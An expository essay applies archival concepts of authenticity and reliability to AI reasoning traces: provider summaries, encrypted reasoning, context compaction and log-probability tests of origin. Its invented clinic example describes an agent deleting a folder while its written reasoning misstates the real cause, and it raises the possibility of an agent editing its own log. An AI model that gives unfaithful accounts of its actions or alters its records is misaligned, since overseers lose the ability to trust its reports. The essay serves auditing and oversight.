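# Establishing the authenticity of AI reasoning traces as records of model behaviour

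## What traces are and how archivists judge records

A reasoning trace is the text left after an AI model has worked on a task. The model generates text, and software may carry out commands that appear in it. A trace can include the chain of thought, which is the text the model generates as working before it answers or acts, or a tool log, which lists the commands the model issued and their results. Many traces include both. The fullest kind is a transcript, which sets out the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and answers of one run in order.

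People read traces to find out what a model did and why. Developers use them to find faults, safety teams search thousands of them for misconduct, and investigators may have little other evidence after an accident. All of them assume that the file is what its custodian says it is, with nothing added or removed, and that its contents match what happened. Archivists treat these assumptions separately, because a genuine medieval charter can contain lies and a forged one can record a gift of land that really took place. Their method of examining documents, called diplomatics, dates back to the seventeenth century.

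### An agent run, step by step

In an invented example, a dental clinic keeps its files on a small server, and last night's backup failed. The office manager asks a software agent, a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, to find the cause and fix it. The agent's working folder contains a notes file in which a former employee wrote that the folder "old-scans" can be deleted when space runs short.

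The model has no direct contact with the server. A program called the harness connects them by passing text to the model and running the commands the model requests, and it usually writes the log too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the clinic's agent follows the same pattern. The harness first collects the material for a prompt: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file permissions, the contents of any notes files, the name of the working folder and finally the manager's request. In Codex, the provider's server then arranges these items into the text that the model receives, of which the user writes only the last few words.

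Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each represent a word or part of one. The model uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. All of the output is produced this way, including reasoning, commands and final answers. Reasoning can influence later output because it becomes part of the sequence. But no step compares a sentence about the model's reasons with the computation that made that sentence probable.

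In the clinic's run the model first generates a remark that the backup log should show the error, and then a request to open that log. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract: the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The harness opens the log, finds a message about a full disk and appends it to the prompt. The model runs again and requests a list of folders with their sizes and dates of last use. After the harness has supplied the list, the model generates this passage:

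> The disk is full. Nobody has opened the files in old-scans for two years, so deleting that folder is the safest way to free space.

The model next generates a delete command. The harness executes it and appends a success code. In one more round, the model starts the backup and the harness returns a message that it finished. The model then writes a closing message telling the manager that the disk was full, the old scans are gone and the backup has run. This output contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

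The finished transcript looks like a single document, but it has several authors.

| Part of the clinic's transcript | Who or what composed it |
|---|---|
| General instructions and tool descriptions | The companies that built the agent and the model |
| File permissions and working folder | The harness, from templates |
| Notes file | Clinic staff, including one who has left |
| Request | The office manager |
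| Reasoning, tool requests and closing message | The model |
| Tool results | The programs that ran on the server; the harness copied their output |
| Times and identifiers | The harness or the provider's server |

The delete request is evidence of what the model generated, while the evidence that the folder is gone comes from the next line, which the harness wrote. For some tools, the clinic's own software doesn't produce the result. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers and sends the customer's program a block listing what ran and what came back. An assessor who wants to rely on a tool result therefore has to find out where the tool ran.

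### Reliability, authenticity and accuracy

The modern archival vocabulary owes much to Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia. Her *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) defines a record as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity, and distinguishes two grounds for trusting it. Reliability is the record's capacity to stand for the facts it is about. An official can treat a reliable certificate of citizenship as if it were the citizenship itself. Reliability depends entirely on the record's creation, specifically on how complete its form is (most systems require at least a date and a signature) and how closely rules control the procedure. Authenticity means that the record is the document it purports to be, and it depends on how people transmit, copy and store the record after it is complete.

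Duranti illustrates the difference with a memo. In one version, a manager signs it and sends it through the records office. In the other, the manager e-mails it straight to an employee without filing a copy or requesting a receipt. Both are originals, but a reader can act on the signed memo and ought to check the e-mail first. An electronic seal or time stamp would show that nobody had altered the e-mail since, but would not make it any more reliable than when the manager wrote it. Duranti thought the makers of electronic systems had their priorities wrong because they invested in seals while record creation grew sloppier, and warned that authentic but unreliable records are useless.

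Duranti's warning applies easily to AI, although Duranti was not writing about it. A cryptographic seal on the clinic's transcript would protect the sentence about unopened files from later editing but would not give anyone a better reason to believe that sentence. Duranti argues that before relying on a record's content, users need to know that someone competent made it under controlled conditions in the regular flow of work, soon after the facts, and had a duty or a direct interest in getting it right. The tool log meets that standard fairly well because the harness records each result immediately and by a fixed routine. The chain of thought is also produced promptly, but it is much less clear what competence or duty could mean for the process that generated it.

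Accuracy is a separate property. The glossary entry InterPARES Trust's *accuracy [English]* equates it, in its archival sense, with the truthfulness of the content, which archivists can establish only by analysing that content. A well-controlled procedure can still produce an inaccurate record. If the clinic's server clock is an hour slow, a sound harness will write the wrong time on every line. The companion entry InterPARES Trust's *trustworthiness [English]* gives the umbrella term for the three properties. Usage varies, however. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022), a paper on using AI to do archival work, defines accurate records as ones whose data are unchanged and unchangeable, which most archivists would call integrity.

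### Identity, integrity and provenance

InterPARES, a long-running international project on preserving electronic records, began in 1999 with Duranti as its director. Its first phase produced the standard account of authenticity. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption", and requires whoever assesses a record to establish its identity and demonstrate its integrity.

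Identity is the set of attributes that distinguish a record from all others. It includes the dates on which people made, sent, received and filed the record, the action it belongs to, any attachments, and the persons involved. InterPARES defines these persons precisely. The author is the person or organisation with the authority to issue the record, or in whose name or at whose command it is issued. The writer has the authority and capacity to put its content into words. The originator owns the electronic address where the record was generated or sent, and the addressee is the person for whom it is meant. Identity also includes the archival bond, which is the record's relationship to the ones before and after it and to all others in the same activity, commonly expressed by a file number.

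A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects, which depend on what the record is for. InterPARES does not require identical bits. A copy of an e-mail keeps its integrity if it preserves the text, the people and the date, even if it looks different on the screen, whereas a copy of a map must also preserve the colours. By that reasoning, the clinic could convert its transcript to another file format without losing integrity, but it could not drop the notes file, because that file was part of the model's input when it generated the delete command.

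Provenance is where a record came from and who has held it. The InterPARES requirements cover it partly under context (the body that created the record, with its mandate, structure and functions) and partly under archives' duty to maintain unbroken custody. Custody alone is a weaker guarantee for digital material than for paper, because software has to rebuild an electronic record from stored bits each time someone opens it, and this can go wrong even when the bits are intact. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (2002), MacNeil, chair of the InterPARES task force on authenticity, therefore adopts a wider "chain of preservation" that covers storage, retrieval and presentation as well as possession. The risk is greatest when a record leaves the system that holds it. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* observes that a system can track every access and block every unauthorised change only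 within its own confines, so those controls no longer protect a transcript that someone has exported and e-mailed.

### The eight benchmark requirements

InterPARES sets out eight conditions that support a belief in the authenticity of records still held by the organisation that created them. The project derived them from databases and document systems in government, universities and business. The right-hand column below, which is not in the original, extends the conditions by analogy to the clinic's agent.

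| Requirement | In plain words | Counterpart for an agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Attributes | Every record carries, inseparably, the facts of its identity, plus who handles it, who keeps the official copy, and what notes or technical changes anyone has added | Model and harness versions, the person who started the run, times, run identifier, files that entered the prompt |
| A.2 Access | The organisation decides who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforces it | Only the logging software can write to the log; the agent's own commands cannot reach it |
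| A.3 Loss and corruption | Procedures prevent, detect and repair damage | Regular backups and a list of changes since the last one |
| A.4 Media and technology | Procedures carry records safely through ageing media and new software | Old transcripts stay readable after the harness changes its format |
| A.5 Documentary form | The organisation fixes what form each type of record takes | A set layout for reasoning, calls and results |
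| A.6 Authentication | Where the law or the organisation needs certified records, rules settle which ones, who certifies them and how | A named officer attests to exported transcripts |
| A.7 Authoritative copy | Where several copies exist, a procedure identifies the official one | A rule that ranks the clinic's file and the provider's copy |
| A.8 Accompanying documents | When records leave the live system, rules settle what has to travel with them | Instructions, tool descriptions and settings go with the transcript |

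Requirement A.2 needs particular attention with agents because the agent itself may be able to tamper with the record, whereas in an ordinary office only employees might do so. An agent that can run commands on the clinic's server may be able to edit the file where the harness logs those commands, unless someone has prevented it from changing that file.

### Presuming authenticity and verifying it

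An assessor can judge authenticity in two ways. One is presumption, an inference from known facts about how an organisation creates and keeps its records, which requires no close study of the individual item. The more of the eight requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets each, the stronger the presumption. Records that a business relies on in its ordinary work have traditionally been presumed authentic in archival theory and law, but InterPARES holds that electronic records also need supporting evidence because people can alter them easily.

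Where the presumption of authenticity is weak or missing, the examiner has to verify the record by studying it alongside reliable information from elsewhere. InterPARES lists several methods: comparing the record with copies held by others or on backup tapes, comparing it with a register of incoming and outgoing records, analysing the text, examining the medium forensically, studying audit trails, and obtaining testimony from a trusted third party. Suppose the clinic's transcript is in a shared folder that every employee can edit, and nobody noted which model the agent was using. The clinic then has almost no basis for presuming that the transcript is authentic, but it could still ask the provider for its copy, or compare the time of the delete command with the server's system log. Someone who receives a trace from a stranger will usually have to start with this kind of verification.

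Authentication is narrower than either. It is a declaration that a record is authentic, made at one moment by a person with the authority to make it. Digital signatures can support such a declaration because they identify the sender and reveal changes in transit, but InterPARES judges them insufficient to establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term.

The case studies behind the requirements give some grounds for caution about relying on a presumption of authenticity. MacNeil reports that organisations relied mostly on passwords and user profiles, followed by rules against editing finished records, audit trails and backups. They took more care over records' integrity than over their identity, and many were confident in their records despite having very few controls. Several cited audit trails as a main safeguard, but the researchers could not find out which actions a trail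 captured or what it recorded about each one, so they could not tell how much support it gave. It is worth asking the same two questions of anyone who presents an agent's log as self-evidently complete. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) concludes from the project's case studies that the best protection lies outside the record, in tight control over how people make and keep it. The case studies are evidence about common practice, but they do not measure how often presumptions of authenticity turn out to be wrong.

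### Whether a chain of thought is a record

So far "record" has meant any trace. Archival science defines the term more strictly, and much digital material does not qualify. *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments* (Duranti and Thibodeau, 2006) gives six necessary characteristics. A record must have a fixed form and unchangeable content. It must have explicit links to other records and an identifiable administrative context. It must also involve three persons (an author, a writer and an addressee) and be part of an action or support one. When the first phase of InterPARES applied this test to 22 working systems, only 12 contained any records. The others mostly held data that kept changing. Duranti and Thibodeau did not consider language models, so applying their test to the clinic's chain of thought is again an extension.

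Fixed form and stable content are uncertain until someone saves the text. Words that vanish after scrolling past on a screen resemble what Duranti and Thibodeau call pseudo-documents, which look like documents but correspond to nothing in storage. They allow one exception for an online catalogue, which counts as keeping its pages even though it assembles each one on demand, because the same request always brings up the same page. But if a language model draws its tokens at random, running the clinic's request again might produce different reasoning and a different folder. Only a stored text can satisfy the condition, and it is not always the text the model generated. In the example that Bolin prints from Codex, the saved reasoning item consists of a short summary and a block of encrypted content that only the provider's server can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex also replaces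 the earlier items in the prompt with a smaller set that represents them.

Links to other records are easier to establish. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that every tool request has a unique identifier, which the software uses to match the request with its result. The order of a transcript also ties the reasoning to the request that follows. A screenshot of the reasoning alone loses these links, along with the administrative context that the full transcript preserves, such as a clinic, a failed backup and a request from a manager with the authority to make it.

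The requirement of three persons is the hardest to satisfy. Duranti and Thibodeau insist that authors, writers and addressees are persons, never computers. Even when a cash machine records a withdrawal with no bank employee present, they treat the bank staff who set the policies and procedures as the real writers. The clinic can count as the author, since the agent acts at its command. The writer is harder to identify. Bank staff decide in advance what a withdrawal slip will contain, but nobody at the clinic, the agent's maker or the model's developer decided what the sentence about unopened files would say, and calling any of them its writer would be a very loose use of the term. The addressee is equally unclear. The closing message is for the office manager, but the reasoning serves as input for the model's own next tokens, and some products never display it.

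The remaining element is the action. The chain of thought comes immediately before the delete command and was part of the input the model used to generate that command, so formally it belongs to the decision. Whether it supported the decision in any stronger sense depends on whether its words influenced the choice, and inspecting the document's form cannot establish that.

A saved transcript of the whole run can therefore reasonably be considered a record of the clinic's activity, and the tool log inside it closely resembles the cash machine's slip. The chain of thought is better treated as part of that record than as a separate record. If it has a counterpart among traditional documents, it may be the draft. Duranti describes drafts as provisional, incomplete by definition, and the product of unregulated steps towards a finished piece of work. Archivists keep drafts and learn from them,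 but they do not trust most drafts as much as an original produced by a controlled procedure.

### Three claims a trace may support

A person who produces the clinic's transcript as evidence might be trying to prove any of the following:

- this model generated this text;
- the agent took these actions;
- these considerations produced the behaviour.

The claim about the text concerns authenticity, which requires proof of identity (which model, which version, which run) and integrity. The claim about actions depends on the reliability and accuracy of the tool log, and it can often be checked independently, for example by looking to see whether the folder is still there. The claim about considerations concerns faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action. Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others.

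Suppose, in this invented case, that the former employee's line in the notes file determined which folder the model deleted. In many repeat runs without that line, the model picks a folder of old installation files instead, while changing the dates of last use makes no difference. The transcript in the clinic's archive is then authentic to the last character, and its tool log is correct, but its reasoning is unfaithful. It may be true that nobody had opened the scans for two years, as the transcript says, but that is not why the model deleted them.

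Suppose the office manager works this out and edits the saved reasoning to cite the notes file as the reason for the deletion. The transcript now gives the real cause, but it is no longer an authentic record of the model's output, because the model never generated those words. A reader who detects the edit may well reject the explanation, even though it is correct.

The claim about actions can also fail on its own. If the server rejects the delete command but a fault in the harness logs a success code, the clinic's transcript is unaltered and comes from the right model, but it records a deletion that never happened.

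Duranti notes that literate societies generally presume a record to be truthful when it is both reliable and authentic. This presumption may be justified for a tool log produced by a carefully built harness. Before extending it to a chain of thought, someone would have to show that the process of generation ties the written reasons to the ones that actually drove the model's behaviour. Faithfulness experiments try to measure this connection.

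### The objection that the criteria are historical

MacNeil, an archivist who helped to write these standards, gives one of the fuller accounts of the criticism of them in *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001). MacNeil traces reliability and authenticity to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence. John Locke proposed grading testimony by the number, integrity and skill of the witnesses and by its internal consistency. Jean Mabillon's 1681 treatise on diplomatics used similar reasoning to infer an unseen past from features of documents that anyone could inspect. Lawyers and historians built on these ideas, and archivists adopted them when archival science emerged in the late nineteenth century. On this view a record is a kind of witness. Its reliability depends on whether its maker was present at the event, and its authenticity depends on whether its keeper preserved the maker's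 account intact.

In MacNeil's summary, postmodern theorists deny that a record reflects a reality that existed before it and independently of it. They think the record helps construct what people then take to be real. They also regard procedures for certifying truth as instruments of power. For example, people usually read a signature as vouching for the content, but they can equally read it as a way to stop further questions about whether the content is true.

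MacNeil takes this criticism seriously but doesn't accept all of it. MacNeil cites the historian Nancy Partner's point that nobody lives as though language gave no access to the world. People can accept a proposition as provisionally true for given purposes and circumstances, and act on it. Societies also want to hold the people who act in their name accountable, which requires records and standards for judging those records. MacNeil agrees with the critics that these standards are human constructions from a particular period, and that archivists should expect to rewrite them as new ways of looking at records appear.

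The point about signatures also applies to traces. A vendor's statement that its logs are cryptographically sealed can end a discussion too early, before anyone asks whether their contents are true.

Archivists have revised the criteria more than once. After the early case studies turned up so few records, MacNeil suggested paying less attention to whether a digital object is fixed and more to whether the system tracks its changes. She also suggested studying particular systems, with all their peculiarities, before framing general rules. Duranti and Thibodeau relaxed the demand for fixity to admit "bounded variability", where an author has set limits within which form or content may vary. They were sceptical of a bolder proposal from the project's first phase, to treat the latest state of a changing object plus a complete log of its changes as the record. They thought this was sound in theory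 if an organisation really used the whole set as its record, but too impractical for that to be likely. Something close to it is now routine in AI agents. Bolin explains that Codex adds new items to the end of the prompt and avoids rewriting earlier ones, because this saves computation. Each prompt therefore contains the previous one unchanged until the harness condenses the conversation.

The idea of the record as witness is harder to adapt. MacNeil remarks that, to a rationalist, a computer looks like the ideal observer, present at every event in its domain and free of self-interest. A harness that logs commands fits this description reasonably well. A model that generates an account of its own reasons may not, because it is not known whether the process that writes the account has any access to the causes it describes. For the chain of thought, the revised criterion of reliability would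 have to be measured agreement between the stated reasons and the causes that experiments can find, rather than the witness's presence at the event.

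## Establishing which version of a trace one has

The clinic's transcript contained the model's reasoning word for word. Most people who read real traces never see the verbatim reasoning, because the large AI companies withhold it and provide a summary or nothing readable. Anyone who then exports, quotes or redacts the trace changes it again. An assessor who mistakes one version for another may attribute to the model a sentence that a different program wrote, or conclude that the model never considered something that an editor had cut.

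### Forms in which reasoning reaches a reader

| Version | Who or what composed the words | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model that did the task | None of the reasoning, though the prompt and settings may be absent |
| Summary | Usually a second model | The original wording and any step the second model skipped |
| Encrypted or withheld reasoning | The model that did the task | All readable text |
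| Exported chat | The user and the model, plus any summary the product displayed | Usually the general instructions, the tool descriptions and the raw reasoning |
| Evaluation log | Testing software, which copies in prompts, outputs and scores | Whatever the provider did not return to the tester |
| Redacted or paraphrased excerpt | The model or its summariser, and then an editor | The surrounding text, and often any sign of how much the editor removed |

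Raw reasoning is easiest to get from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the person running it can save every token. Getting it from a commercial model usually requires working for the developer or having a special agreement. In October 2025, customers who needed full reasoning from the Claude 4 models had to contact Anthropic's sales team, according to the company's *Extended thinking*.

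The label on a trace is a poor guide to which version it is. Anthropic's software delivers summaries in a field named "thinking", and an evaluation log may copy that field under the heading "reasoning". A reader of the log can tell whether the text is the original reasoning or a summary only by knowing which provider and settings the tester used.

An excerpt also depends on an editor's judgement. If the editor quoted exactly, someone with the stored file can search for the words and see what surrounds them, but they can't do this with a paraphrase. A gap in a trace can come from careful privacy practice rather than concealment. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, for example, advises developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to delete every later block of reasoning as well.

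### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

Other companies' software reaches these models through an application programming interface (API), and the developers document what the API returns. None of the three developers provides raw reasoning to ordinary customers.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation current in November 2026, says that one model does the task and another writes the summary. On the Claude 5 models and later ones, the summary is off by default, so the reasoning block arrives with an empty text field unless the customer's software requests the summary. On Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models that return summaries, the text opens with a few lines of more detailed reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this because no setting returns the original reasoning.

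Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls to tell the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. When summaries are on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning, and nothing in the block distinguishes the two. A line such as "Disk full, deleting old-scans next" could summarize either the model's reasoning or an update written for the person watching.

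OpenAI likewise withholds the reasoning text. Customers can opt in to a summary, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists the levels of detail available. The cryptographer Green (2026) notes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that ChatGPT users also see only summaries. The API described in Google's *Gemini thinking* returns only the final answer by default, with summaries available on request.

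A reasoning field may be empty because the customer's settings suppressed the summary, the model skipped reasoning on an easy request, or the provider withheld a passage for safety. Anthropic puts withheld passages in a separate "redacted" block, which a customer's program can silently discard if it looks only for ordinary reasoning blocks. A fault can also leave the field empty. A 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes summaries that came back empty at one of the available settings, and a respondent reproduced the problem on three GPT-5 models.

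Token counts can be used to check whether the readable text is complete, because all three companies charge for the full reasoning, whatever they display. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. If a trace with that count contains a "chain of thought" of a hundred words, most of the reasoning is missing, though one cannot tell from the count what the missing part contained.

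### Encrypted blocks and their signatures

A model that pauses for a tool result needs its earlier reasoning to continue, but many customers use a mode in which the provider doesn't store the conversation. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request. OpenAI calls this "encrypted content", Google calls it a "thought signature", and Anthropic puts it in a field named "signature". According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, the Gemini 3 models check these signatures more strictly than earlier models did.

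The word "signature" is misleading here. Anyone with the signer's public key can check an ordinary digital signature. Green examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 and concluded that they appear to use authenticated encryption, which encrypts text with a secret key and makes any change to it detectable. The blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and altering the encrypted data always produced an error. Tests found no digital signature in what Anthropic calls a "signature". If Green is right, only someone with the provider's secret key can check a block.

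A provider's acceptance of a block used to indicate only that the provider's system had made it, not that the block belonged to the conversation around it. Green found that both companies accepted unaltered blocks in other sessions and even in other people's accounts.

Anthropic has since tightened its check, and says the API now returns an error unless a block comes back with the same general instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. This applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. The purpose is to stop competitors extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. As a side effect, an account holder can test a saved conversation by sending it back. If the API accepts it, that suggests nobody has altered what came before the block.

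That test has gaps. When a block has an empty text field, Anthropic ignores anything a customer later types into it, so someone could insert an invented rationale there and the request would still go through. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked one, can have it read. If a journalist submits a leaked transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without an error and the model answers anyway, which the journalist could easily take as confirmation. Anthropic includes a list of dropped blocks in the response, which shows whether the reasoning was dropped.

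An error by itself is weak evidence of tampering. On 23 January 2026, a fault caused "invalid signature" errors when customers moved conversations between cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) warned that responses from the first eight hours of that day might keep failing on a different platform after the repair. Harnesses that rewrite earlier messages during a normal run can also fail the newer check.

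Duranti's *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* compares digital signatures to medieval seals, which verified a document's origin, certified that it was intact and made it hard to dispute. An encrypted reasoning block can let the provider verify a trace's origin and confirm that it is intact. In a dispute between the clinic and a patient, it helps neither side unless the provider agrees to open the block or testify about it.

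### How long runs lose their early context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long agent run can exceed this limit. Providers and harnesses therefore condense or remove older material while the run continues.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one such method, in which Claude summarises the earlier part of a conversation on the provider's side and the summary replaces the original messages. The customer's software can request this, or the API can do it automatically once the input reaches a chosen size. The most recent turns can be kept word for word. OpenAI has a similar feature, in which the server condenses the context partway through a response and then continues generating. This produces an encrypted item that OpenAI does not intend people to read. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact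 a Response with Previous Response ID*, users' messages are kept verbatim, but a single encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

Other methods delete text without summarising it. With the settings described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server clears old tool results or old reasoning before the prompt reaches Claude. The customer's own log can still contain everything the server cleared.

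Suppose the clinic's agent had run sixty commands before the deletion. Its fourth command opened a file stating that old-scans held the only copies of some X-rays, and the server later removed that result from the prompt to save space. The warning was therefore no longer in the prompt when the model issued the delete command. The log still shows the file's contents above that command, so a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model had the warning in its input and deleted the folder regardless.

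A model can also lose access to earlier reasoning when nobody has shortened the conversation. Older Claude models receive none of the reasoning from previous turns once the user sends a new message, and OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 work the same way by default. The `reasoning.context` field in OpenAI's responses records which rule applied. Changing models has a similar effect, because one model often cannot read another's encrypted blocks. This may happen without the customer requesting it, if a router chooses a different model or a fallback model takes over after a refusal.

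Software between the harness and the provider can add text to the prompt. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* explains that the gateway can have a separate model summarise the conversation and put the summary at the front of the prompt. A log that the harness wrote before the request reached the gateway will not contain that summary.

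To reconstruct what a model received at a given step, an assessor needs the request as it reached the provider and a list of the changes the server then made. If those are missing, the assessor can check the input-token counts, since a sharp fall between two consecutive requests suggests that material was removed.

### Original, copy and authoritative record

The original of a paper document is its first complete and effective version. Duranti argues that a digital original in this sense disappears as soon as someone closes it. An archive can keep only the ability to reproduce it. Duranti therefore distinguishes the stored record, which is the data and the rules for presenting them, from the manifested record, which is what appears on a screen or reaches another system.

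The stored file of a trace may contain an encrypted block, a token count, several identifiers and an empty text field, while the viewer displays only the final answer. A screenshot of the viewer therefore omits the details an assessor needs most. The assessor should ask for the stored file, in the format in which the software first saved it, and the name of the program used to view it.

Even in the stored file, some parts are closer to the original than others. The harness issues the commands and receives most of the results, so its log is the closest thing to an original record of those. The reasoning first existed as text on the provider's server, and the clinic's file is at best a partial copy of it. If the provider stored nothing, the clinic may have the only surviving copy of the reasoning, in encrypted form, and the provider the only key, so neither could produce the text alone.

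InterPARES asks organisations with several copies to decide in advance which one is authoritative. For agents, this may mean naming more than one. The clinic could treat the harness's log as authoritative for commands and results, and the provider's copy, if there is one, for the reasoning.

### The details that identify a trace

The table below extends the archival attributes of identity and integrity, by analogy, to a model's run.

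| Detail | What to obtain |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full identifier returned with the response, and any other model that took a turn |
| System prompt | The exact general instructions, with the tool descriptions and any files the harness inserted |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar controls where the model accepts them, the level of reasoning effort, and whether summaries were on |
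| Harness version | The agent software and its version, plus any gateway between it and the provider |
| Time | The time of each step, the time zone and the clock that supplied it |
| Run identifier | The identifier of the run, and those of its responses, reasoning items and tool calls |
| Exporter | Who or what made this copy, when, from which system and in what format |
| Edits | Redactions, format conversions, shortened context and dropped reasoning, with the person or program responsible for each |

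People often leave these details out. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, observes that publishers' policies on AI-assisted writing rarely ask authors whether prompts, logs or model versions are available. Anyone who wants to recompute the output with the same model will need most of the list.

Sampling settings have become less informative. Researchers used to report temperature routinely, which controls how random the choice of each token is. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it whenever reasoning is on, and recent Claude models reject any value other than the default. The assessor can use this as a small consistency check. If a log lists a temperature of 0.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, either someone added the figure afterwards or an intermediate program removed the setting before sending the request. Reasoning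 effort is now more useful to record, and it should be recorded for each step because OpenAI lets customers change it during a conversation.

### A missing model version

Suppose that in October 2025 the clinic used a Claude model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, to rank waiting patients by urgency. A patient at the bottom of the list complains that the model ranked her low because of her unpaid bills. The saved file has a paragraph of about ninety words under "thinking". It discusses pain, swelling and the time since her last visit, but not her bills. The clinic wants to reply that the model's written reasoning never mentioned the bills, but the file identifies the model only as "Claude Sonnet".

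At least two models fit that name. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. If the clinic used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the clinic's reply is correct, although the bills could still have influenced the ranking without appearing in the text. If it used Claude Sonnet 4, a second model wrote the paragraph, and the clinic has no basis for its reply because the original reasoning may have discussed the bills at length.

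Other evidence might show which model it was. Amazon's request logs, if the clinic kept them, would contain the full identifier. A count of 2,600 output tokens for one paragraph and a short list would mean that the paragraph was a summary. A reasoning block placed after a tool result would point to the newer model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not support reasoning between tool calls. If the clinic can find none of this, it can tell the patient only that the saved text does not mention her bills.

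## Checking that the named model produced the text

A full model identifier in a log can still be wrong. A hosting company may answer some requests with a cheaper model, a gateway may reroute them, or a person may type a paragraph into the file. Anyone who has the named model's weights, the numbers it computes with, can test by calculation whether it produced the text. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but for a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, only the developer and those it gives access can run the test. The test also needs the verbatim reasoning, because a summary usually comes from a different model.

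### Scoring the logged tokens

Suppose the clinic's agent used an open-weight model that a hosting company ran. An assessor rebuilds the prompt exactly as the model received it, adds the logged reasoning and passes the whole sequence through the model once. No new text is needed. At every position, the assessor reads off the probability that the model gives to the token in the log. The average log-probability of the logged text is

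$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the logged token at position $t$, and $L$ is the number of logged tokens. The closer the average is to zero, the more predictable the text was for that model. The table applies the formula to four tokens from the clinic's transcript, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

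| Logged token | Probability, claimed model | Log | Probability, other model | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| safest | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| way | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Average | | −0.83 | | −1.91 |

Multiplying the probabilities shows that the phrase is 75 times as likely under the claimed model. Almost all of that comes from "safest". The other three tokens alone would favour the claimed model by only 1.5 to 1, so an assessor needs long passages.

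This comparison shows only which of two candidates fits better. To judge whether the claimed model fits at all, the assessor has to know how predictable its own output normally is at these positions. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a suitable score. The surprisal $s_t$ of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed. The model's full list of probabilities at each position also gives the surprisal to expect on average, $H_t$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The score is

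$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

If the claimed model's probabilities give an expected total surprisal of 3.35 for the four tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.33, and the actual total is 3.32, then $z$ is about zero and the text is typical of that model. If the other model's probabilities give an expected total of 3.80, with a standard deviation of 1.24, and an actual total of 7.64, then $z$ is 3.1. API-TAIL classifies a response as atypical when $z$ is above 3, but four tokens are far too few to rely on that threshold.

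A normal score is limited evidence of origin, because text copied from a different run of the same model would also score normally, and a bland sentence written by a person might too. The plain average is even easier to manipulate. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compressed a model's weights to save memory, then adjusted its temperature until its average matched that of the original model. Detectors that relied on the average then did little better than chance.

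### Why a rerun gives different words

Giving the model the same prompt again is a simpler test, but it usually won't reproduce the text when the software draws tokens at random, unless the software reuses the same random numbers. Runs also diverge at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

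The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software uses the batch to select its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, and that this choice determines how the numbers are grouped and added. A word in the clinic's transcript can therefore change depending on how busy the server was.

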